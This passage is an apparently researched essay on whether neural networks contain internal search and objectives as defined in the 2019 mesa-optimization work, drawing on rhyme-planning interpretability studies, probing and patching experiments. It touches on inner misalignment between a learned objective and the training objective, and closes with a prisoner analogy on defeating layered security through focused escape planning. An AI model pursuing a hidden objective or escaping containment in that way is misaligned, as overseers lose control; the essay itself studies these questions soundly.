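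The thermostat is the standard example of a simple controller. As Demski notes, real thermostats explicitly represent a target temperature, so they seem to have the objective that the definition requires. To exclude them, one has to show that they don't search. But one could describe a thermostat as searching over "up" and "down". If the target is 20°C and the room is at 18°C, heating might bring the room to 19°C in the next few minutes, while without heating it would fall to 17°C. "Up" scores higher because it ends 1 degree from the target and "down" ends 3 degrees from it.

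An ordinary thermostat does none of this. It checks whether 18 is below 20 and switches the heating on. An engineer could build another that computed both future temperatures, and the two might behave identically. In the second device, the engineer could change the prediction for "down" from 17 to 20 and see the heating go off, whereas the ordinary thermostat contains no such number. Being able to describe a system as a search is therefore poor evidence that it performs one. John Wentworth makes the related point in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) that an optimal controller might minimize an expected cost under some model without representing that model or optimizing over it.

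A test for scores of rejected options thus excludes the ordinary thermostat, but not the classifier, which computes a score for every label it rejects. The distinction between selection and control doesn't exclude the classifier either. Demski argues that when options are infinitely hard to evaluate, the system must produce one and hope that it is good, which is pure control. When they are very easy to evaluate, the system can check every option and output the best. The last layer of a classifier does this, so by this measure it is an extreme case of selection.

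Demski describes a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others, as the most basic kind of selection, and says its power is limited because it allows only one iteration. A classifier's last layer has the same limit, so a definition of search might require it to proceed in steps, with early scores affecting which candidates come next.

By the end of the post, Demski suspects that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. On this view, one could analyze a classifier from the inside, as a comparison of labels, or from the outside, as a system with one chance to name the photograph. Calling the last layer a selection would then be harmless. But Hubinger and colleagues wanted "optimizer" to describe a system's internal structure, so they can't use this answer unless they also say which structures make the inside view appropriate.

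### A matter of degree

Some of these difficulties come from expecting a yes-or-no answer to whether a process is a search. Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and says that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. A*, which can evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, is a central example, and the thermostat is the central counterexample. People solving problems fall in between, since they may evaluate only a few dozen candidates and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations, finds the solution without evaluating any candidates, so Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call it a search.

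On this view, a classifier with three labels searches a little, so no rule is needed to exclude it. But counting candidates gives some odd rankings. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces scores all of them each time it produces one. The chess master in de Groot's experiment considered 44 positions. By this count, a language model choosing the word "the" is over two thousand times as search-like as the master choosing a move.

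In a reply to a comment, Vendrov suggests a better measure, which is how much of the optimization the search itself accounts for. Suppose a network took five steps of gradient descent through a space with a billion dimensions and then acted. Vendrov wouldn't call this very search-like, because most of the optimization would come from whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal. The same reasoning seems right for a classifier, where most of the optimization comes from the earlier layers, which produce the activations that give "cat" the highest score. But the measure depends on the baseline. The final comparison of scores accounts for all of the improvement over choosing a label at random, but almost none of the improvement over a network with the same last layer and poor activations.

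In the same discussion, Wentworth objected to counting candidates at all. For Wentworth, a search takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing actions and checking their consequences is only the brute-force way to do this. The toy classifier does not qualify, because it has one scoring rule and cannot accept another. But Vendrov pointed out that Gauss-Jordan elimination would qualify. Another commenter complained that the description seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

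That reply could exclude many familiar searches that have a narrow range, such as a chess program with a fixed evaluator. Shannon's program could pursue different objectives if a programmer changed its coefficients, but so could a classifier if someone changed its weights. To count the chess program as a search but not the classifier, Wentworth would need to say how easily a system must accept a new objective, and from whom.

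Treating search as a matter of degree also changes what one can conclude from finding it. The 2019 safety argument concerns an inner search that directs the whole network's behavior. Comparing three labels in the last layer gives little reason to expect such a search. Comparing more candidates wouldn't give much more reason if they were only words in a sentence that an attention head was reading. It matters what the candidates represent, which is obvious for a classifier's labels because programmers chose them, but much less obvious for activations in the middle of a network.

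## What would count as a candidate among a network's activations?

The activations in the middle of a network don't come with a list of candidates like a classifier's labels. Researchers look there for features, which are patterns of activation that track something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a country. Most features aren't candidates. For example, when a language model reads a line about a carrot, some of its activations represent the fact that the line is about a carrot, rather than "carrot" as a word the model might write next.

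Rhyming verse is a good place to look for the difference, because only a few words suit the end of a line and researchers can recognise them if they appear early in the activations.

### From feature to candidate

A hypothetical model has to finish a line about a hungry man with a rhyme for "grab it". One activation represents the sound and adds 3 points to every word that rhymes. Each word also has its own activation, which adds 2 points for "rabbit", 1 for "habit" and 3 for "jaguar". The totals are 5 for "rabbit", 4 for "habit" and 3 for "jaguar", which doesn't rhyme, so the model writes "rabbit".

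A candidate has to stand for an option that is open to the system. The activation for "rabbit" does, but the one for the sound stands for a property that several options share. A feature can also strongly affect the answer without being a possible answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a way to read words from a model's activations. For each word, the method finds the direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word now or later. When one of Anthropic's Claude models was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its activations contained "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. "Spider" was a step towards the answer rather than a candidate for it.

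The same researchers produced real competition between two representations by blending the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the blend roughly in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other. Both countries were represented and one lost, but both were interpretations of the input. One could count an interpretation as an option, since the 2019 definition is loose about what a search space contains. That would bring back the triviality objection, because any network that recognises a blurred photograph settles on one interpretation of it.

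A candidate must also be distinguishable from its rivals. The sound activation supports "rabbit" and "habit" equally, so it can't represent one as opposed to the other. Several candidates could still share one list of numbers, as long as a researcher can separate them.

Changing a candidate should affect only that option. If a researcher sets the "rabbit" activation to zero, the total for "rabbit" drops to 3, "habit" stays at 4 and the model writes "habit". If the researcher removes the sound instead, the totals for "rabbit", "habit" and "jaguar" become 2, 1 and 3, and the model writes "jaguar". Both interventions change the output, but only the first lowers a single option. It's better to check this with scores than with probabilities, because probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others.

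Finally, a candidate must be able to be present and still lose, as "habit" does with its 4 points. The definition requires this because a system can't select by score if it only ever represents the option it selects. A waiter's order slip meets the other requirements but not this one. It names a dish that the kitchen could cook and distinguishes that dish from the rest of the menu. Changing the slip changes what the kitchen cooks, and the cook may even warm a particular plate in advance. But the slip never includes the dishes that the customer considered and turned down.

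### Information that nothing uses

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so it can't show that a feature meets these requirements. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show that a successful probe can mislead. They gave several models the first sentence of a short story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would name. For Llama-3 8B the probe did well, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

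If the activations at the end of the prompt had determined which animal the model would name, replacing them should have changed the animal. Hanna and Ameisen replaced them all with activations from the end of another prompt that had led to a different animal. The model named the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. This doesn't prove that there was no plan, because a plan could have been stored at several positions. But a plan would have made little difference to the words before the animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", and "small, curious" would describe a squirrel just as well.

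Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families as they completed couplets. They focused on the token at the end of the first line, a line break. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, such as words, parts of words or line breaks. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. In couplets, probes on the largest model of each family predicted the coming rhyme much more accurately at the line break than at the tokens after it.

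Ma and Rui then patched the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the patch had almost no effect at any layer they tried. Those models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may receive a copy of the rhyme through attention that later computation doesn't use. Even in Gemma, the patch replaced everything at that position and moved the model from one group of rhymes to another, so it doesn't show that the model had represented "night" as distinct from "light".

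Readouts in plain English have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put activations into words and another to reconstruct the activations from those words. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a couplet, the method produced an explanation that the model planned to end the couplet with "rabbit". Anthropic warns that these explanations can be wrong and sometimes include details that were never in the text. An explanation that listed two possible rhymes would therefore still need to be tested with an intervention.

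### Rabbit or habit

The best evidence of competing words inside a language model comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model makes a separate forward pass for each token it writes, but attention lets later passes use activations from earlier positions. A word represented at the line break can therefore affect the whole next line.

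Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended with "jaguar". As in the invented example above, suppressing one word led the model to use the other candidate, while suppressing the rhyme removed what the two words had in common.

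So "rabbit" meets the requirements fairly well. It is harder to tell whether "habit" was already a candidate or became one only after "rabbit" was removed. The new ending alone doesn't settle this, because a model can reach "habit" by improvising. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no sign that it had prepared the word. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues about the sound and about compulsion ("had to") combined to favour it.

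Two facts suggest that Claude didn't improvise "habit". The "habit" feature was active at the line break before anyone intervened, and the words leading up to the ending changed from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which suits the new ending. A more direct test would leave "rabbit" unchanged and gradually strengthen "habit". If "habit" was a serious candidate, it should need less strengthening than a word that nothing in the context suggests.

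A word that researchers inject into the activations can also determine how a line ends. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?* that the Anthropic researchers could inject the feature for "green" and get a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that injected words appeared in the new line in 70% of a sample of 25 poems. A word's control over the ending is therefore no evidence that it was previously a candidate.

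It is also unclear how the model came to write "rabbit" rather than "habit". Much of the selection happened before the end of the line, since the model had by then written "like a starving", so a final argmax over word scores raised by the two features can't fully explain it. The interventions don't show whether an evaluator compared the two words or whether the stronger feature had more effect on what came next. The result may also be atypical. Jacopin notes that the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan a rhyme.

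### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen wanted a stricter test of planning than whether someone can decode a future word. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation that both causes it to write a particular word or concept more than one token later (forward planning) and causes it to write earlier words that lead up to that word or concept (backward planning).

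Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model can write "is" without that representation, since "is" would suit any other capital just as well.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that correctly writes "an" before "accountant" may already have represented the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by asking Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The test contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these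 cases right.

The smaller models sometimes failed for reasons other than being unable to find the noun. In a similar test, a model had to work out how many animals were left and choose between "is" and "are". Small models did the subtraction correctly but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Either they worked out the number too late to affect the verb, or the number had no effect on it.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary models that break a layer's computation into features that are easier to interpret, to see what the successful models were doing. In Qwen-3 14B they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and that activated other features promoting "an". When they set the features for the planned noun to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, the probability of the correct article fell. Multiplying those features by five in cases where a model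 had failed raised the probability sharply, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Both effects appeared almost entirely in the "an" cases. "A" is much more common than "an", so a model can usually get it right by default.

The pattern for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, just because the two patterns happen to be similar. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun now hurt about as often as it helped. This is good evidence that "accountant" affects the article through intermediate steps.

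The experiment measured how the chosen noun affected the article, so it isn't evidence that the model considered another noun. Someone who handles financial records could also be a bookkeeper, which would take "a". A model could meet both conditions by comparing the two nouns and settling on "accountant", or by going straight from the description to "accountant" without representing "bookkeeper", and the experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

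The articles "a" and "an" are competing options, but only in the usual sense that every language model scores possible next tokens and outputs one of them. "Accountant" helps determine which article the model outputs but isn't itself one of the options, so it looks more like part of an evaluator than a candidate.

### Couplets with little preparation

Hanna and Ameisen also tested longer-range planning, using 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually prepared little and wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to match. It then wrote a word with that sound.

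These rhyme features are even less specific than the "sound" in the invented example. For a line ending in "stayed", the Qwen models had separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. To test the features' role, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed a couplet's rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected another couplet's rhyme features. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning.

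To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that a model had written with and without the injection, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model supply that word while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned the altered line around the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to reach. The model did about equally well with either line. When they stopped steering, it ended the altered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

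Hanna and Ameisen found some hints of more local preparation. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models often produced the word and sometimes a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase to fit.

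Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the added difference favoured "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

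The test for preparation was to delete the first line and the last word, then have the model fill in the gap. If the line had been leading up to a rhyme in "-ick", a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" should produce "trick" unusually often. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. In every model, pushing it towards a noun also changed how often it used "a" or "an" before that noun.

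The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen-3 models, but Maar and colleagues counted any effect above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a model chose the correct article, or whether an altered line suited its new rhyme better than the original line did. Small models may well make preparations that are too weak to pass these harder tests, and Maar and colleagues agree that the effects are weaker in small models. The interventions also differed in how much they captured. Hanna and Ameisen admit that their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, while Maar and colleagues used an average difference, which captures everything that separates two groups of lines.

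The disagreement hardly matters to the question of candidates, because in the couplets both teams mainly changed a rhyme. A rhyme such as "-ight" covers "light", "night", "fight" and other words, so a model that represents "-ight" has narrowed its options without representing any of them individually. There may be no candidates for the last word until the model reaches it. Whether one can search a space by narrowing it, without listing its contents, is a separate problem.

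### Planning without a rival

These studies define planning in different ways.

| Study | Term | What the activations must represent | What changing them must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Planning | A later token | Change the next token and at least one other on the way, and remove the later token |
| Maar and colleagues | Successful implicit planning | A property of a later token, such as its rhyme | Change the later token and the words before it, which must make it more likely |
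| Hanna and Ameisen | Latent planning | A particular later word or concept | Change that word and the words that prepare for it |
| Ma and Rui | Causally active planning site | The rhyme | Redirect the output to a different rhyme |

Ma and Rui also use a weaker term, "planning-compatible representation", for information that a probe reads much better at one position than at others. Their stronger term doesn't require the words in the middle of the line to change. Nainani and colleagues do require this, but they don't require the new words to suit a particular ending. The difference matters for the Qwen couplets, where injecting a new rhyme into the larger models changed the middle of the line more than ordinary random variation did, but the changed words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better.

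None of the definitions requires a second option or a score. This isn't a flaw, since they are meant to distinguish planning from improvisation. But it means that a model, like the order slip, can meet any of these definitions of planning without searching.

In one example, Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B to write code that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The correct code contains a comma, followed by an instruction to sort by item "1", because programmers count from zero. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and left out the instruction. By their definition, the model had planned the "1". But no rival took its place. If the model had been comparing "1" with "0", it might have written the comma and then "0" when the feature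 was suppressed.

In another program, the model was computing a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. Suppressing a feature for a "2" in the formula made the model abandon the formula and start on a different method, which didn't work. But the model could have come up with that method after the intervention. To show that it was a rejected candidate, researchers would have to find it in the activations of the normal run, as they did with "habit".

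Finding a word in the normal run doesn't always show that it was a candidate, either. Jacopin studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and writes that "both models search" but only Gemma commits. The main evidence for search is that rhyming words appear in the middle layers. In Llama they fade before the last layer, and Llama often fails to rhyme. A word that appears and then fades might be a rejected candidate. It might equally be an association that the model never used, like the animals that the probes could read. Jacopin's interventions worked at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, but had no effect at the line break. The choice of rhyme is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary next-token choice, and it doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning.

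Two experiments in the Anthropic paper on verbalizable representations are more revealing, because they involve explicit choices. In one, the researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies and the model could choose either, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the activations, "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choice. The activations therefore contained a decision that controlled the output, but little sign of the alternative at the point where the researchers looked. The model might have compared the strategies in earlier layers, or gone directly from "sad" to "switch".

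In the other experiment, the researchers asked a model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was strongly present in its activations. Across fourteen categories, the internal ranking of ten possible answers closely matched their ranking in the output. The method scores every word in the vocabulary, so it would produce what looks like a list of scored candidates whether or not the model had considered any alternatives. The match also became closer in later layers, as one would expect if the method was picking up the final scores as they formed. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby", so the representation controlled the answer. But this doesn't show that the model had considered rugby, because the researchers deliberately chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely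 answers.

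## What would count as an internal objective that scores the candidates?

Even if a researcher found "rabbit" and "habit" as rival candidates in a language model's activations, they still wouldn't know what decided between them. Under the 2019 definition, an objective that the system explicitly represents must make that choice, but Hubinger and colleagues left open how to recognise such an objective.

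Suppose a network picks routes for a delivery van, choosing between a motorway, a river road and a hill road. Only the motorway has a toll, and the network tends to avoid tolls. That preference could be "explicitly represented" in at least three senses, which require different tests.

### From a separate module to a bare tendency

On the strongest reading, the network contains a separate part that takes any route and returns a score, say 1 for a toll-free route and 0 for a toll route. Shannon's chess formula was an evaluator of this kind. To test for one, a researcher could patch in a route that the network didn't generate, such as a ferry that charges a toll. The part should return 0, and the network should rank the ferry lower, just as it does the motorway. The researcher could also replace the part with one that gives 1 to flat roads, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the network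 then avoids hills as competently as it used to avoid tolls, its objective was separate from the rest. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may only accept routes in a format that the researcher got slightly wrong.

A weaker reading requires only that each candidate have a number, readable from the activations, and that these numbers decide which candidate wins. The river road's number could come from one set of weights and the hill road's from another. The test is to change a number and see whether the choice changes as predicted. Suppose the numbers are −0.51 for the motorway, −0.20 for the river road and −1.30 for the hill road, so the network picks the river road. Raising the hill road's number by 1 should make no difference, because −0.30 is still below −0.20. Raising it by 1.2, to −0.10, should make the network pick the hill road. If the network switched after an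 increase of 0.5, or didn't switch after an increase of 5, the number would not be the score that decides the choice.

The direction of the effect also matters. If a researcher raised my_utility for one path in the badly written maze program from AXRP, the program would become less likely to take that path, which would show that the number is a cost.

A number can pass these tests without representing tolls. If the toll road is also the widest road, the network might be avoiding wide roads. The researcher would need to test the network on a narrow toll road and a wide free one to find out which property the number tracks. Under this reading, a classifier's logits also count as an internal objective. Researchers use roughly the same reading when they interpret certain activations in a Sokoban-playing network as the values of paths.

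On the weakest reading, the preference exists only in how the computation unfolds. The network might just have learned to leave any road with a toll sign. Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) gives the example of a small network in a maze game with keys and chests, which could learn to follow the wall until it sees a key and then move towards the key. Nothing in this network compares amounts of keys, and the only selection is the maximum over possible actions in the last layer, though someone watching might conclude that it compares its options and prefers to have more keys.

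The network has no score to alter, so a researcher can only damage one of its rules. If it loses the rule for approaching keys, it should keep following the wall. A system that searched for ways to get keys might find another way, if the damage left its search intact. A researcher could also test the network without damaging it, by placing a key behind a glass wall. The rule would make the network push against the glass even though it could walk around. This test isn't conclusive either, because a planner that doesn't know about glass would do the same.

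If such a tendency counted as an explicit objective, the word "explicit" would exclude nothing, and the bottle cap would again be an optimizer. That leaves the two stronger readings. In the discussion below the post, Barnett proposes that something is explicit if one could easily extract the information. But this depends on the researcher's tools. A network's objective would become explicit when someone published a better probe, even though the network hadn't changed. It seems better to ask whether later parts of the network use the score, which the intervention on the hill road tests.

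### Habit or preference?

It would be convenient if a system's choices could show whether it has an evaluator. They can't, even in a very simple case. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability with which a generator proposes option *a*, and let *s*(*a*) be the score that an evaluator gives it. The system picks the option with the highest value of

log *p*(*a*) + *s*(*a*).

The van's generator, which has learned from past deliveries, proposes the motorway, the river road and the hill road with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The evaluator scores them 0, 1 and 1. Adding these scores to the natural logarithms of the probabilities (−0.51, −1.20 and −2.30) gives totals of −0.51, −0.20 and −1.30. The van takes the river road, which has the highest total, but would have taken the motorway without the evaluator.

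Now take any function *g* of the options, add it to the first term and subtract it from the second:

log *p*(*a*) + *s*(*a*) = [log *p*(*a*) + *g*(*a*)] + [*s*(*a*) − *g*(*a*)].

Each option's total is unchanged, so the choice is the same. The first bracket is the logarithm of a new proposal distribution, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant shifts every total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option is chosen.

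If *g* equals *s*, the evaluator disappears. The new proposal probabilities are proportional to *p*(*a*) times *e* to the power *s*(*a*), which gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.27. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. A system that has only this distribution and picks the most probable option also takes the river road. One can also move everything into the evaluator instead.

| System | Proposal probabilities | Scores | Choice |
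|---|---|---|---|
| Habit and a dislike of tolls | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 1, 1 | River road |
| Habit only | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | None | River road |
| Scores only | Equal | 0.59, 0.89, −0.20 | River road |

Watching the van for longer doesn't help distinguish the three systems. Suppose they chose each route at random, with probability proportional to *e* to the power of its total, instead of always taking the best one. All three would then use the motorway on 36% of trips, the river road on 48% and the hill road on 16%.

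A new toll on the river road wouldn't distinguish the system with an evaluator from the one with only a habit. The evaluator would lower that road's score to 0, and the van would go back to the motorway, but a generator can learn to respond to toll signs and could make the same switch. For every situation *x*, there is some function *g*(*a*, *x*) that moves the preference between the evaluator and the generator. Even assuming that the evaluator is the same in all situations wouldn't determine the split, because one can still move any function of *a* alone.

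The one partial exception is an option to which the generator gives a probability of exactly zero, because no finite score can get it chosen. But an observer who never sees the van use a certain road can't tell whether the generator never proposed that road or the evaluator rejected it every time. The same difficulty arose with DENDRAL's missing methyl groups.

There is still a fact about whether the van has an evaluator. The three systems do different things internally, so a researcher can tell them apart by intervening. Setting the scores to zero sends the first system back to the motorway and leaves the last with a three-way tie. The system with only a habit has no scores to set. The researcher would have to find the scores first, and failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none.

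The order in which the rankings appear could also help distinguish the two cases. In the first system, a probe might show the motorway ahead in an early layer and the river road ahead in a later one, after the toll score is added. In a network whose proposals already reflect the preference, the motorway might never be ahead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a network can build up one set of proposals over several layers, and a partial result can look like a complete ranking that a separate score later changed.

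Some systems instead draw a few options from the generator and keep the one with the best score, so their choices depend on the number of draws. With one draw, the van uses the motorway 60% of the time. With five, it does so only when all five draws are the motorway, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the generator had absorbed the dislike of tolls and nothing scored the draws, the van would use the motorway 36% of the time regardless of the number of draws. So if researchers could suppress or add candidates inside a network, the effect on its choices would be good evidence about whether the preference is in the generator or the evaluator. It could also be partly in both. The generator might already propose the motorway less often than expected from the delivery records, and an evaluator might mark it down further.

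*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on the 2019 definition, notes that one could argue even sparse linear regression (fitting a formula that uses only a few of the available variables) performs a search. One reason such arguments are hard to settle may be that, as with the van, "it generates and evaluates" and "it has good habits" can both describe the same choices, and people who have seen only the choices will tend to use whichever description they find more natural.

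### Can the objective arrive with the input?

The van's penalty for tolls was stored in its weights, so it stayed the same from one trip to the next. A user can also give a language model an objective in the prompt, such as finding the cheapest route in one prompt and the flattest in the next. People disagree about whether a model that gets its objective this way is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

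The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued in an online discussion that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, meets the 2019 definition whenever it optimizes something a user asks it to. It will do this for almost any request. GPT-4 also does many things that aren't optimization, but so do humans. Bushnaq's best argument concerned gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. Gradient descent has no objective of its own and reduces whatever function a programmer gives it. If an optimizer needed a fixed objective, gradient descent wouldn't be one, yet the 2019 paper clearly treats it as an optimizer.

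A commenter replied that "gradient descent" refers to two different things here. In general, it is a procedure with two inputs, a model *f* and an objective *o*, written GD(*f*, *o*). In an actual training run, the programmer has already filled in *o*, which leaves a procedure with one input, GDₒ(*f*). The paper is about the second type, because it refers throughout to *the* base objective and *the* mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer would therefore need an objective of its own already filled in. The commenter thought it far from obvious that trained models would have one, and said that GPT-4 doesn't. Another participant described the distinction as one between a model that can optimize in some contexts and a model that does so consistently.

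Bushnaq seems right that the definition, as worded, doesn't require the objective to stay the same. But the commenter seems right that the paper needs a stable objective, because the inner alignment problem assumes one mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. If the model takes on a new objective with every prompt, there is no single mismatch to correct, and it matters who writes the prompts and whether the model really adopts the objectives in them.

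Reconciling the two sides by saying that GPT-4 has a fixed objective, to do well at whatever the prompt asks, would use the same trick as writing a classifier's label as an input. For a van that follows instructions, it would mean writing the score as *S*(*a*, *i*), a single unchanging function of the route *a* and the instruction *i*. An intervention would be more informative. A researcher could replace the representation of "flattest" with that of "cheapest" halfway through a run and check whether the scores of all the routes change to match. If the van still avoided tolls when told to find the fastest route at any price, part of its objective would come from the weights.

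Bushnaq's evidence about GPT-4 is also limited to what the model can do. A model that answers a request for a flat route may be scoring routes by flatness, or it may have learned which routes people suggest when someone asks for a flat one. In the second case, the instruction changes which routes the model proposes, and nothing needs to score them. So even if the definition allows objectives to arrive with the input, this evidence doesn't show that GPT-4 meets it.

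The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has defended what looks like the opposite requirement, that an optimizer must be able to take on a different objective. The argument appears in a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post about small transformers whose layers reproduce steps of gradient descent on one particular loss. A program that returns 2*x* for every input *x* gives the derivative of *x*², but unlike a program that can differentiate any function, it contains no method for differentiating, so handling *x*³ would require writing another program. According to nostalgebraist, the transformers resemble the program that only returns 2*x*, and calling them optimizers is vacuous for the same reason that calling a brick an optimizer would be.

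A definition can require an objective to be both fixed and replaceable. The objective is fixed if the system's inputs can't change it, and replaceable if someone could change it from outside while leaving the search intact. Shannon's chess program, with its replaceable coefficients, meets both requirements. A van that takes instructions has an objective that is replaceable but not fixed. A van that has only learned to leave roads with toll signs has no separate objective to replace.

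The post's author accepted the idea that an optimizer is a search process one can retarget, but was unsure how to apply it. The author didn't know whether it would be enough if a prompt could switch a circuit between three objectives, or if no prompt could but changing one parameter inside the network would. The author also asked how much of a circuit a researcher can change before it becomes a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target, and suspected that there might be no clear cutoff. This is probably true, but it is less of a problem than it might seem. Changing one number so that a circuit avoids hills instead of tolls is clearly retargeting, and retraining half the network clearly isn't. A researcher could simply report how large the change had to be.

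### Would humans qualify?

Barnett argues that humans, usually given as the standard example of a mesa-optimizer produced by evolution, don't fit the definition because most human optimization is implicit. By Barnett's account, the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most when it makes a decision, so most of the optimization happens in the heuristics that produce those few. Barnett also sees little reason to think that the brain compares even these against an explicit objective, and predicts that it will be very difficult to extract any coherent reward function from a human brain.

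The van's problem also arises with people, and in their case nobody can yet set the scores to zero. Barnett grants that describing people as optimizers is often the best one can do from the outside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. But Barnett claims that better descriptions will replace this one as researchers learn how brains make particular decisions.

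One commenter objected that some people clearly search for plans that serve an explicit goal, and gave the attackers of September 11, 2001 as an example. Barnett accepted that someone who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet, writes down their costs and picks the one with the lowest cost would count as doing this, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate in a similar way. But people spend most of their time walking around, looking for food, talking and working, and Barnett thinks an explicit utility function describes little of this.

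Another commenter replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment working out how to escape. Carol reads, exercises and sees friends, and would walk out only if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on escaping, half of it watching the guards and half thinking hard about plans. Suppose the prison has five layers of security and each works 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five fail together, and if the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make all five layers fail at once. Psychologically Bob is much more like Carol, but a prison architect should group him with Alice. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit optimization accounts for *any* appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

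The story is a good reply to the point about how people spend their days. It doesn't answer Barnett's doubt about the decisions themselves, because it assumes that Bob spends his half hour of hard thinking comparing plans against a goal. Perhaps plans occur to him until one feels right, and we would have to examine what happens inside his head to find out.

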